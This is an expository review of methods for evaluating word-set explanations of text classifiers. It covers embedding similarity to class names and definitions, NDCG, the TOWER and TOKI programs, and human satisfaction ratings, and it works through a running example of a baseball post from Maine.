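Human rationales are expensive, and most text collections have none. But every class has a name, and some have a written definition, so an evaluator can instead measure how close an explanation is in meaning to the name or definition. For example, "pitcher" and "inning" are close to "baseball" but "maine" is not, so a program could pick out "maine" as the odd word in {pitcher, inning, maine}, as a person would.

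None of the three words occurs in the name "baseball", so counting shared words doesn't help here. The comparison has to measure how similar the words are in meaning to the name.

### Turning closeness in meaning into a number

A program learns word embeddings, the rows of numbers that stand for words, from a large collection of texts, in such a way that words used in similar surroundings get similar rows. The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, which treats them as arrows and measures the angle between them:

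cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

Real embeddings have a few hundred numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "baseball" is (4, 3), "inning" is (3, 4) and "maine" is (−3, 4), so each arrow has length 5. The similarity of "baseball" and "inning" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and that of "baseball" and "maine" is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

GloVe and fastText are older collections of word embeddings. Sentence-BERT is a model that turns a whole sentence into one embedding, so it can also compare a list of words with a class name in a single step.

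### Scoring a ranked list

Rogov and Loukachevitch, in *Evaluating the Performance of Interpretability Methods in Text Categorization Task* (2023), compared LIME, SHAP and a method based on attention, using a BERT classifier. Their first procedure treats an explanation like a page of search results. The class name is the query, the words are the results, and each word's cosine similarity to the class name is its relevance. The score is NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines:

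DCG = Σ (relevance of word j) / log₂(1 + j)

NDCG = DCG of the explanation / highest possible DCG for this text

The first word counts in full, the second is divided by 1.58 and the third by 2, so a relevant word counts more near the top. Sorting all the words in the text by their similarity to the class name gives the highest possible DCG.

For the baseball post, suppose the similarities to "baseball" are 0.70 for "inning", 0.65 for "pitcher", 0.50 for "ball", 0.20 for "dropped", 0.15 for "maine" and 0.10 for each of the other five words. The DCG of "pitcher", "inning", "maine" is 0.65 + 0.70/1.58 + 0.15/2 = 1.17, and the highest possible value for three words is 1.36.

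| Ranked list | NDCG |
|---|---|
| inning, pitcher, ball | 1.00 |
| pitcher, inning, ball | 0.99 |
| pitcher, inning, maine | 0.86 |
| pitcher, inning, the | 0.84 |
| Average of all lists of three words | 0.42 |

The classifier relies on "maine" and does not rely on "the", but the two lists that contain them score almost the same. A list that puts "inning" first gets the perfect score, although "pitcher" has more influence on the classifier. Anyone could produce that list without running the classifier, by sorting the words of the text by similarity.

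The score also depends heavily on the length of the list. If the list contains all ten words of the post, a random order scores 0.74 on average, and even the worst possible order scores 0.58. An NDCG value therefore means little without the score of a random list of the same length.

### A real post from Maine

Rogov and Loukachevitch show how this works on a post from a baseball discussion group. The post is about how long pitchers may take to throw and warm up, and it ends with the sender's name and an address at "Penobscot Hall, University of Maine". The classifier correctly assigned it to "baseball". The three methods returned these words, in order of weight:

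- LIME: inning, pitchers, not, maine, of, are, hall, is, reliever, pitch
- SHAP: relieve, catcher, mound, pitchers, inning, ball, pitch, ups, throws, required
- Attention: catcher, ball, mound, pitchers, allowed, warm, off, pitch, inning, reliever

Only four of LIME's ten words have anything to do with baseball. Yet its NDCG is slightly higher than SHAP's with two of the three kinds of embedding:

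| Embeddings | LIME | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Sentence-BERT, one word at a time | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

LIME benefits from having "inning" and "pitchers" as its first two words, while SHAP's first word is "relieve", which probably has a low similarity to "baseball" in GloVe and fastText. Changing only the embeddings moves SHAP from last place to first.

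The ideal lists also contain odd words. All three include "hall", and the one from Sentence-BERT also includes "ryan", the sender's first name. This is probably because "hall" often appears near "baseball" in phrases such as "Hall of Fame", and "Ryan" is the surname of a famous pitcher. In this post, both words come from the signature. If the classifier had learned to recognise people by their addresses, listing "hall" would still raise an explanation's score on this measure.

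It is unclear whether the classifier used "maine", "not" and "of". Rogov and Loukachevitch ran LIME with 500 altered copies, a tenth of the default number, and with so few copies LIME can give weight to words by chance. Deleting each of the odd words in turn would have helped to distinguish a flaw in the classifier from noise in LIME.

### Treating the whole set as one sentence

In the second procedure, Sentence-BERT turns the whole list into one row of numbers, which the program compares with the row for the class name. For the baseball post, the similarity is 0.58 for attention, 0.56 for SHAP and 0.51 for LIME. LIME comes last this time, but the gap is small given that six of its ten words are unrelated to baseball. A single number also doesn't show which words lowered it.

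Rogov and Loukachevitch then applied both procedures to two collections: 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts from internet discussion groups, and a set of abstracts of scientific articles in 34 subjects. They averaged the scores over lists of one, three, five and ten words:

| Collection and procedure | LIME | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, NDCG with Sentence-BERT | 0.752 | 0.717 | 0.650 |
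| 20 Newsgroups, NDCG with GloVe | 0.630 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| Abstracts, NDCG with Sentence-BERT | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| 20 Newsgroups, whole list, words separated by spaces | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.277 |
| 20 Newsgroups, whole list, words separated by commas | 0.395 | 0.375 | 0.320 |

LIME has the highest average in every row, so its poor result on the baseball post was not typical. The order of SHAP and attention is less clear, because Rogov and Loukachevitch write that SHAP scored well below attention, but in their averages for 20 Newsgroups, SHAP is higher. The last two rows show that the scores are sensitive to punctuation. Putting commas between the words raised every score by at least 0.04, more than the difference between LIME and SHAP in either row.

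These results show that LIME's words tend to be closer to the class name. They show that the words are also easier to understand only if one accepts Rogov and Loukachevitch's explicit assumption that the more similar an explanation is to the category's name, the more understandable it is. Rogov and Loukachevitch did not ask judges whether this holds for their lists. They note that LIME also did best in an earlier experiment in which people guessed the class from the explanation, but that experiment used other texts and classifiers. The assumption fails in some obvious cases, such as the list "baseball, baseball, baseball", which would score perfectly without explaining the classifier's decision.

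### Deciding word by word

An evaluator may want a verdict on each explanation instead of an average score. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) defines a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and has a plausible explanation. Its program, TOWER, compares each of LIME's top words with a one-word class name and labels it related, unrelated or undecided. In one configuration, TOWER accepts an explanation if at least one word is related.

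Comparing the set with the class name can reveal some well-known faults. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate, but for some decisions it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. In one set of embeddings, "Post" had a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", so a program can easily flag it.

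Cho and colleagues tested this more widely by adding an irrelevant sentence to training texts, using a different sentence for each class, so that the classifier could learn to use these sentences as shortcuts. The more texts contained such a sentence, the fewer predictions TOWER accepted. Removing random words from the training texts made little difference, as expected, since this gives the classifier no new shortcut.

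The results were much worse on classifiers that people actually use. Three of the researchers judged 328 explanations from eight such models and considered 293 trustworthy. TOWER accepted only 40% of these 293. Of the explanations it accepted, 92% were trustworthy, but accepting every explanation would have given 89%. These figures imply that TOWER accepted about 39% of all the explanations, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that an explanation was trustworthy. Its rejections were somewhat more informative, since it rejected 48% of the untrustworthy explanations, compared with about 22% of all explanations. However, that 48% is only ten of 21 cases, and most of the explanations it rejected were trustworthy.

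### How TOKI finds related words

Some of the words that TOWER misses are related to the class name only through another word. "Extension" has little to do with "computer" on its face, but it is closely connected to "file", and "file" to "computer". Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, use such links in a program called TOKI. It first builds a list of keywords for each class:

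1. Explain the classifier's correct decisions on the training texts, for example with LIME.
2. For each class, collect the words from these explanations in a pool.
3. Group the pool into clusters of words with similar embeddings.
4. Average the embeddings in each cluster and compare the result with the class name. If the similarity is high enough, every word in the cluster becomes a keyword. The remaining words are non-keywords.

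"Extension" can enter the list for "computer" because it shares a cluster with "file", and the program compares the class name with the whole cluster rather than with each word alone.

To judge a new decision, TOKI takes the words in its explanation and finds the most similar word in the pool for each. If that word is a keyword, the word from the explanation counts as related. TOKI then adds up the weights on each side and accepts the explanation if

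total weight of related words ≥ total weight of unrelated words

Several kinds of embedding vote on which words are keywords and which are related, so that no single one decides the result.

### The baseball post passes

Suppose TOKI counts "pitcher", "inning" and "ball" as related to baseball and "maine" as unrelated. The related words have a total weight of 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, against 1.0 for "maine", so the explanation passes. It would still pass if "maine" had a weight of 3.9, almost twice that of "pitcher". The rule only checks whether most of the weight is on related words, so it can miss a shortcut that has less than half of the total weight.

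Unrelated words can decide the class even when they have less weight than the related ones. The post "We watched every inning in Maine" scores −2.4 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.1, so the classifier correctly puts it under "baseball". TOKI accepts the explanation because 1.5 is more than 1.0, but without "Maine" the score is −0.9 and the class changes. Deleting all the unrelated words at once and checking whether the class changes would catch this case with one extra query. It would not catch the original post, which still scores 1.6 without "Maine". An evaluator looking for shortcuts should therefore list the unrelated words as well as recording the verdict.

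TOKI considers only correct decisions, since a wrong one is untrustworthy by definition. Wrong decisions are easy to exclude on test data with known labels. But Tung and colleagues also recommend TOKI for monitoring classifiers in use, where nobody may know yet which decisions are correct. There, TOKI could be applied to the wrong decision about the post on the glass pitcher from Maine. The explanation of that decision would pass too, since "pitcher" has a weight of 2.0 and "maine" 1.0.

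### A test on about 8,000 predictions

Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on 8,086 correct predictions, each labelled trustworthy or untrustworthy. The labels all go back to people, but in different ways:

- For film reviews and newsgroup posts, they reused a crowd study by Dong Nguyen from 2018 and counted an explanation as good if workers who saw the highlighted words confidently guessed the classifier's output.
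- For CAMS, a collection of social media posts about the causes of mental health problems, and *HateXplain*, they compared explanations with the words people had marked. An explanation was good if at least half of its words were among the marked ones.
- For reports about software problems, they used reviewers' ratings of whether the words were related to the class and unambiguous.
- For a mixed collection of reviews, news and other texts, three trained people judged LIME's explanations directly, after guessing the class themselves.

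The labels for CAMS and *HateXplain* amount to a precision score with a cut-off: at least five of an explanation's ten words had to match the words people had marked. If people had marked only four words in a post, no explanation could pass, however sensible it was.

Because most of the predictions were labelled trustworthy, accuracy is a poor measure. The main score was the G-mean, which combines the share of good explanations the program accepts with the share of bad ones it rejects:

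G-mean = √(share of good ones accepted × share of bad ones rejected)

Accepting everything gives 0, and so does rejecting everything. Tossing a coin gives about 0.5. The table compares TOKI with a version that measures each word's similarity to the class name directly, as TOWER does. Both use LIME:

| Collection | Predictions | Labelled trustworthy | G-mean, direct comparison | G-mean, TOKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
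| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 87% | 0.437 | 0.789 |
| CAMS | 1,945 | 62% | 0.435 | 0.854 |
| *HateXplain* | 3,306 | 91% | 0.117 | 0.797 |
| Software problems | 2,232 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.815 |
| Mixed collection | 245 | 92% | 0.437 | 0.831 |

(Tung and colleagues print 0.007 for direct comparison on software problems, but the two shares they report give 0.07.)

On *HateXplain*, direct comparison rejected nearly all explanations, accepting only 1.4% of the good ones and 1.6% of the bad ones. One likely reason is that the class name in the paper's examples, "toxic", often appears with chemicals and waste and is not close in meaning to insults aimed at a religious group. TOKI accepted 96.1% of the good explanations and rejected 66.1% of the bad ones.

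The clusters may not account for all of this improvement. Direct comparison needs a fixed threshold for every word, while TOKI only checks whether the nearest word in the pool is a keyword. The experiment made both changes at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

The G-means also don't show how many false alarms a user would face. On the software reports, TOKI rejected about 31 of the 45 bad explanations, but also about 81 good ones. A developer who checked every rejected explanation would find a real problem in slightly more than a quarter of them, compared with 2% in the whole collection, so TOKI is useful for deciding what to look at first. It is weaker as a final verdict, since its accuracy on these reports was 0.958 and accepting every explanation would have given 0.980.

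Tung and colleagues also tried using the classifier's confidence as the test, accepting any prediction with a probability of at least 0.9. This was worse than TOKI on every collection. In their abstract, they report a 142% advantage in accuracy for TOKI, but the largest gain in their results is 46%, from 0.640 to 0.933 on *HateXplain*.

The program is slow with LIME. On *HateXplain*, building the keyword lists took 98 hours on a laptop, and each new decision took more than two minutes. Replacing LIME with word omission cut these times to just over an hour and about 1.5 seconds, but the G-mean fell to 0.697.

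### Where thresholds come from

Any such judgement needs a cut-off for "related". Cosine similarities from different embeddings are not on the same scale, so one cut-off won't work for all of them. TOWER and TOKI both set the cut-off automatically. They take the 1,000 most common English words, form about 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs, and search for the cut-off that best separates the two groups.

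This is convenient, but synonyms set a strict standard for the task, because most words are not synonyms for the topics they belong to. "Pitcher", for example, is not a synonym for "baseball". A cut-off that suits "big" and "large" may therefore reject many good reasons, which is consistent with the direct comparison rejecting almost everything. Pairs of topics and typical words, such as "baseball" and "inning", would be closer to the task.

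Cho and colleagues also allow a word to count as undecided if its similarity is close to the cut-off, because a difference of 0.01 can't separate a good reason from a bad one. This reduces wrong verdicts but leaves more cases for people to check.

TOKI's second threshold determines how similar words must be to share a cluster. If it is too loose, all the words end up as keywords and every explanation passes. The best value was between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the classifier. Tung and colleagues chose 0.3 after comparing results on the same labelled predictions that they used for the test, so the scores in the table may be somewhat optimistic. A user with a new classifier would need some labelled explanations to check the setting.

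### Class names that make poor references

Direct comparison works best when the name is specific. About half of the explanations that TOWER clearly misjudged came from three collections of reviews with the classes "positive" and "negative". A reviewer who dislikes a film writes "dull" or "too long", and these words rarely appear in the same contexts as "negative". The other misjudged explanations often belonged to broad classes such as "joy", "sports", "science" and "health".

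Low similarity can still reveal a fault in a sentiment classifier. Tung and colleagues describe an Amazon review that a BERT classifier confidently and correctly called negative. The words with the highest weights included "back", "the", "anything" and "through", and their low similarity to the class suggested a fault. The researchers confirmed it by changing the text. When they removed some of these words, the classifier called the review positive, although it still contained "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review also reversed the classifier's decision.

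Opposites cause the reverse problem. Words such as "expensive" and "cheaper" occur in the same kinds of sentence, so GloVe gives them similar embeddings. The same is true of "positive" and "negative", so a word that is close to one is often close to the other. If a classifier classified a review as negative because of the word "excellent", its explanation could pass. A sensible safeguard is to compare each word with the names of all the classes and count it as related only if it is clearly closer to the predicted one. Cho and colleagues say a better version of TOWER should take other class names into account.

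Words with several meanings are another source of error. "Bank" can relate to economics or to a river, but GloVe and fastText give it the same vector in both cases. For the same reason, "pitcher" in the post about the glass pitcher would look like a good reason for "baseball". Some of the embeddings in TOKI depend on context, but a set of single words leaves out most of it.

### Using a full description

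Cho and colleagues suggest replacing the class name with a group of words that describes the concept in more detail, such as a definition. A definition of baseball might be "a game in which a pitcher throws a ball to a batter, played in nine innings". The name "baseball" shares no words with the post, but the definition shares "pitcher" and "ball", and also "innings" if one ignores the plural.

Hospital records are useful for examining this idea because every diagnosis and procedure has an official code with a written description. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) checked how much these descriptions overlap with the words professional coders had marked as evidence. They reduced all words to their basic forms, removed common words like "of", and calculated the share of the description's words that appeared in the marked passage.

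For most codes, the typical overlap was zero or close to it. It was strong for a few, such as "snoring" and "pericardial effusion", where doctors tend to use the same words as the official list. The overlap can be low even when the marked words are good evidence. For example, the code for high blood pressure is described as "Essential (primary) hypertension". If the coder marks "hypertension", the overlap is 1/3, and if the coder marks the abbreviation "HTN", it is 0. For "Personal history of nicotine dependence", the marked passages include "former smoker", which shares no word with the description.

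Embeddings should handle "smoker" and "nicotine" better than exact matching does, but Beckh and colleagues did not test this. Two of the researchers did compare the wording by hand when a model's evidence shared no words with the passages that coders had marked. In about half of these apparent failures, the model's evidence had the same meaning as the marked passages.

A longer description is not necessarily a better reference. The marked passages were about two words long on average, so they could not cover a ten-word description. With exact matching, it makes more sense to calculate the share of the explanation's words that appear in the description. Words such as "primary" or "personal history" still affect a comparison that uses sentence embeddings, even if no doctor would write them.

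### A good match without the classifier

An experiment in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) shows both the strength and the weakness of descriptions. The researchers took 100 codes that their model had predicted from hospital discharge summaries. For each code, they showed a physician the code's description and up to four short passages. Three passages came from classifiers, including their own model. The fourth came from a program that didn't use the classifiers and picked the four consecutive words most similar to the description, with some context on either side.

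| Source of the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the description | 48 | 20 |
| The researchers' own model | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| A simpler neural network | 36 | 13 |

The physician found the passages chosen by similarity informative about as often as those from the best model. This somewhat supports the assumption that explanations closer to a description tend to be more plausible, at least for passages with context. It also shows that a reader can find an explanation informative even if it contains no information about the classifier. The similarity method had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers left out the pairs of documents and codes in which the document shared no words with the description, about 12% of all pairs.

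Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to replace the physician with a program. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the passages and code descriptions to predict whether the physician had called a passage informative. On codes and documents absent from the training data, it was right 60.6% of the time. Since the physician had called about 58% of the passages uninformative, always predicting "not informative" would have been nearly as accurate. Accuracy rose to 67.2% when the training data included other passages for the same document and code.

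The program's design may explain part of this weak result. It joined the two embeddings and gave each number a fixed weight, so the total was a score for the passage plus a score for the description. This sum doesn't measure whether the passage matches the description. If a passage about smoking scores higher than one about blood pressure for one code, it scores higher for every code. A program that used the cosine similarity between the two embeddings would be a fairer test of whether descriptions can predict a physician's judgement.

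### Who writes the description

When an evaluator writes the description, its wording can easily change the result. "Umpire" and "home run" count as related to baseball if the definition mentions them, but may not otherwise. An evaluator who has already seen the explanations may be tempted to add words from them. It is safer to write the description before seeing the explanations, or to take it from the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data, since those state what the class was supposed to mean.

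If a class has no useful name, a program can write the description from the classifier's behaviour. Du and colleagues give a language model sentences that the classifier reliably puts under a label and ask it for several possible descriptions. A second model then checks what share of the sentences imply each description, and the description with the highest share is the best summary of the label.

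A description of this kind can be used to check whether an explanation fits what the classifier has learned. For the baseball classifier, it might read "posts about baseball, often from Maine". "Maine" would then count as a related word, and {pitcher, inning, maine} would match the description well, so the evaluator would no longer notice that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. To find shortcuts, the description has to say what the class should mean. Comparing that description with the one that Du and colleagues' method produces could reveal "Maine" before anyone looks at an explanation.

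## Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them

Similarity to a class name can only estimate what a reader would think of an explanation. An evaluator can also ask readers directly, which needs no reference and no access to the classifier. Their answers measure satisfaction, but they also depend on factors other than the choice of words, such as word length and whether the reader agrees with the prediction.

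### Setting up the task

For the baseball post, a judge might see the text, the predicted class and the set {pitcher, inning, maine}, and rate the set from 1 to 5. The judge needs the predicted class to know what the words are supposed to explain, and the text to see what the explanation leaves out. If the display also shows weights, the rating reflects the format as well as the words, so a weighted list could score higher than a plain list of the same words.

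The judges should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for explanations meant for the public. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead asked five master's and doctoral students with backgrounds in computer science or computational linguistics, who are closer to developers than to ordinary users.

These students rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on interpretability, which is how easily a person can understand the model's reasoning from it, and on agreement, which is how closely it matches the reasoning a person would use. The instructions included worked examples and described every point on both scales. A 3 for interpretability, for instance, meant that the explanation contained useful information but also noise or irrelevant details. The students had to judge how well the words supported the model's prediction, whether or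 not the prediction was right.

Such instructions make ratings more consistent, but they also determine what the ratings mean. To get the top score for interpretability, an explanation had to highlight only the most relevant words. Judges can't know which words are relevant to the classifier, so they will probably judge relevance to the topic instead. The explanation {pitcher, inning, maine} would then lose a point on both scales for including "maine", even though the classifier uses that word.

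### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguish the goodness of an explanation from satisfaction with it. Independent researchers can judge goodness with a checklist, by looking at the explanation alone. Satisfaction is the user's judgement after working with the system. To measure it, they wrote eight statements, each with five possible answers from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (5). Several of the statements fit a word-set explanation poorly:

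| Statement, in paraphrase | How it fits a set such as {pitcher, inning, ball} |
|---|---|
| I now understand how the tool works. | The set covers one decision, not the whole classifier. |
| The explanation is satisfying. | It fits. |
| It has enough detail. | It fits, though some readers may miss the weights. |
| It seems complete. | It fits, but readers can't tell that "maine" is missing. |
| It tells me how to use the tool. | It hardly applies. |
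| It is useful for my goals. | The study has to give the judges a goal. |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is. | One set contains no information about accuracy. |
| It helps me judge when to trust the tool and when not to. | Judges would need to see several decisions. |

An evaluator can reword the scale's first statement as "From these words, I understand why the classifier put this post under 'baseball'" and drop any statements that don't apply. The evidence for the original scale may not hold for the new version, so the evaluator should check that answers to the remaining statements still correlate with one another.

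That evidence is also fairly thin. Hoffman and colleagues started with nine statements and asked 35 practitioners at a research meeting whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped the only statement for which agreement was a bad sign, that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many of the practitioners found it confusing. This is a loss for word sets, since an irrelevant word is one of the easiest faults for a reader to notice. Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, meaning the answers to different statements tended to correlate.

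Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, with a p-value just under 0.08. The published scale has eight statements worth up to five points each, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The difference was large, but the bad explanations contained false statements and irrelevant details, while two word sets for the same post usually differ much less.

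Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), with the five-point answers. A similar questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, has ten items, but its only validation was one small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024). *ProfileXAI* (2025) had a language model play different types of user and fill in seven items based on Hoffman and colleagues' survey. This is quick and may help find badly worded explanations, but it doesn't measure satisfaction, because no person gave a judgement.

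### Ratings, scales and choices

A single rating takes a few seconds, so each judge can assess many explanations, but it doesn't show what the judge liked or disliked. A scale with several items can show this and reduces the effect of accidental answers, but each explanation takes longer to rate. In a forced choice, the judge sees two or more explanations and picks one. This is easy even for people who can't say whether an explanation deserves a 3 or a 4, but it doesn't show whether any of the explanations is good.

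Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, used both a rating and a choice. They recruited 42 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and showed them film reviews classified as positive or negative. Two of the explanations were global. One listed words from a logistic regression that imitated the classifier, and the other gave rules from a decision tree that did the same. LIME and Anchors provided the other two, which were specific to the review. Participants learned the class of one review and rated all four explanations, in shuffled order, from 1 to 5. For another review, they chose the explanation they trusted most and said why. There were 39 valid choices:

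| Explanation | Average satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (global, words) | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree (global, rules) | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors (local, rule) | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME (local, words) | 2.55 | 2 |

The ratings for logistic regression and the decision tree differ by only 0.08, but 27 people chose logistic regression and 9 chose the decision tree. If people had no preference between the two, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.004. Satisfaction and trust are different questions, which may explain part of the contrast. A choice can also reveal a preference that many people share but that is too slight to change their ratings. Even the winner's rating only reached the middle of the scale.

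Global explanations scored higher than local ones in both formats, by 0.49 for words and 0.34 for rules. The format made a difference of less than 0.1. Each person rated each method on only one review, and Cesarini and colleagues report no significance test for the ratings, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The participants' reasons help explain the result. Even some who chose the decision tree said its words were "really related to the movie" or that it sounded like a review. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that global explanations fit common sense better, while local ones can include less common words that seem unnatural. Only one person trusted anchors most, although anchors had helped participants most when they classified reviews themselves. How much an explanation helps people therefore needs to be tested separately from how much they trust it.

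### Human-made and computer-made explanations

Preference tests can help show whether an explanation program matches a person. Hutton and colleagues had crowd workers compare word sets chosen by people with sets from a classifier. In one collection of texts, the two kinds were practically indistinguishable, and the workers had no clear preference. In another, they had a small but statistically significant preference for the classifier's sets. The classifiers of 2012 were much simpler than today's, but the result shows that people don't necessarily prefer human-made word sets.

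Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) similarly found that, in direct comparisons, crowd workers often preferred free-text explanations written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to those that crowd workers had written for existing datasets. In both cases, people may have preferred the machine's explanations for how they looked or sounded. Their preference doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

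Explanation methods are also hard to compare when each comes with its own classifier, because people's preferences may reflect differences between the classifiers. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained a neural network to pay attention to the words that people had marked. Human judges considered its explanations better than those of a network trained without the marks, but this may be because the network trained with them relied on more sensible words.

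In a study by Wang and colleagues, five students rated explanations from B-cos and three other methods for interpretability and agreement. They rated explanations of 50 texts, half from a hate-speech collection and half from news, giving 1,000 ratings on each scale. B-cos scored significantly higher than the other methods on both. However, B-cos is a network design that lets users read each word's contribution directly, not a model-agnostic method, so its explanations described a B-cos model while the other three described an ordinary BERT classifier. Wang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using only texts on which both models predicted the same label, but two models can reach the same label because of different words.

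A survey can also test whether the numbers in an explanation match people's sense of what is important. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022) did this for a program called T-EBAnO in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*. T-EBAnO uses a network's internals to find groups of related words, then changes each group and computes how much it influenced the prediction. 108 people each evaluated two explanations for each of 20 texts, giving 4,320 judgements. T-EBAnO's influence scores correlated strongly with these judgements.

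A strong correlation is reassuring only if the classifier's scores are sensible. In another example from the same study, a network gave "Politician-1 is an awesome man" a toxicity score of 0.17 and "Politician-1 is an intellectual" a score of 0.89. (The researchers replaced the politician's surname with "Politician-1".) Nothing in the second sentence is toxic, so if the program chose the same words as people to justify the score, it would be wrong.

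### Which qualities go with satisfaction

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) examines which qualities of an explanation predict people's satisfaction with it. In the study, 206 people each rated 30 counterfactual explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The explanations were for tables of data and did not use word sets. Each stated what change would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income for a loan applicant. Removing ten people who failed several quality checks left 5,880 complete sets of ratings from 196 people.

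The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether someone could make the suggested change) and trust that the change would lead to the desired outcome. Completeness also contributed. Without feasibility and trust, the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Complexity was largely independent of the other qualities, so more detail did not necessarily make people less satisfied.

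These results don't show that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied. Each person gave all eight ratings of an explanation, so someone who liked it overall may have rated it highly on everything. Consistent with this, a single factor accounted for 40.5% of the variation in the seven qualities, and feasibility, consistency and trust were all closely tied to it.

Feasibility also has no obvious equivalent for most word sets. It matters to someone who can rewrite the text, such as the sender of a message that a spam filter has blocked, but not to someone who only reads the baseball post. Completeness is more likely to apply. Domnich and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that named several causes, even if the additional causes were not true. If readers have the same preference for sets of words, they may find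 {pitcher, inning} too short, even though deleting these two words is enough to change the class.

Domnich and colleagues also grouped the participants by their ratings. The groups differed significantly in experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) and in medical background (p = 0.016), but not in age or education. Doctors may therefore not share the preferences of computer science students.

### How people misread highlighted words

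Readers have to understand what an explanation shows before they can judge it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether they do. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in red to indicate its importance to a model. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were actually random, so a systematic difference in ratings between words of the same shade had to come from the way people read them.

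The shade had by far the strongest influence on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But other things mattered too:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings, probably because people mixed in their own opinion of what should matter.
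- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

One worker gave a coloured full stop a 3 because they didn't see why it would be important. In the baseball post, "pitcher" would probably seem more important than "ball" in the same shade, partly because its coloured box is almost twice as wide. A reader might also discount "maine" because it has nothing to do with the topic, even though the highlight should show that the classifier relies on an unrelated word.

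Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real attributions from Integrated Gradients instead of random shades. Word length influenced the ratings in all three experiments, and sentence length and presentation order did in two.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP values. They again found an effect of word length. With random shades, a word's perceived importance moved towards that of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, so a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours made a word seem more different from them than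 it was. With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so it is clearer that neighbouring words have an effect than which side it comes from.

Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the influence of word length, and that adjusting the colours reduced the drift over time. Word sets are simpler because they don't use different shades, but highlighting them in the text still gives longer words wider boxes. Printing the set as a plain list next to the text avoids the boxes. Showing a fixed two-word phrase as one unit also means readers don't have to judge each word separately.

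### Approval that doesn't come from the words

Even a meaningless explanation can make people more willing to accept a prediction. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each version of the task had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. In some versions, workers saw the prediction of a classifier with 87% accuracy, with or without a heatmap of the ten words in the review that it weighted most heavily. In another, the program highlighted ten words at random.

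Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of cases in which people gave the same answer as the classifier. Trust was 78.7% with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Both were significantly higher than with the prediction alone, so highlights raised trust even when they contained no information about the classifier. The 5.3-point difference between them was also significant, which means the choice of words also had an effect. Researchers who left out the random heatmap would have attributed the whole increase to the quality of the explanations.

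Telling people the classifier's accuracy had a similar effect. They followed the classifier more often when told that it was about 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than guessing on this task. The increase disappeared when the message added that the classifier was right 5 out of 10 times.

Judges' ratings can also depend on whether they agree with the prediction. The set {pitcher, maine} correctly explains why the classifier put the post about the glass pitcher under "baseball", but a reader may rate the set low because they know the label is wrong. Suppose judges ignore the words and give 4 points to any explanation of a correct prediction and 2 to any explanation of a wrong one. Explanations would then average 3.9 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 3.5 for one with 75% accuracy.

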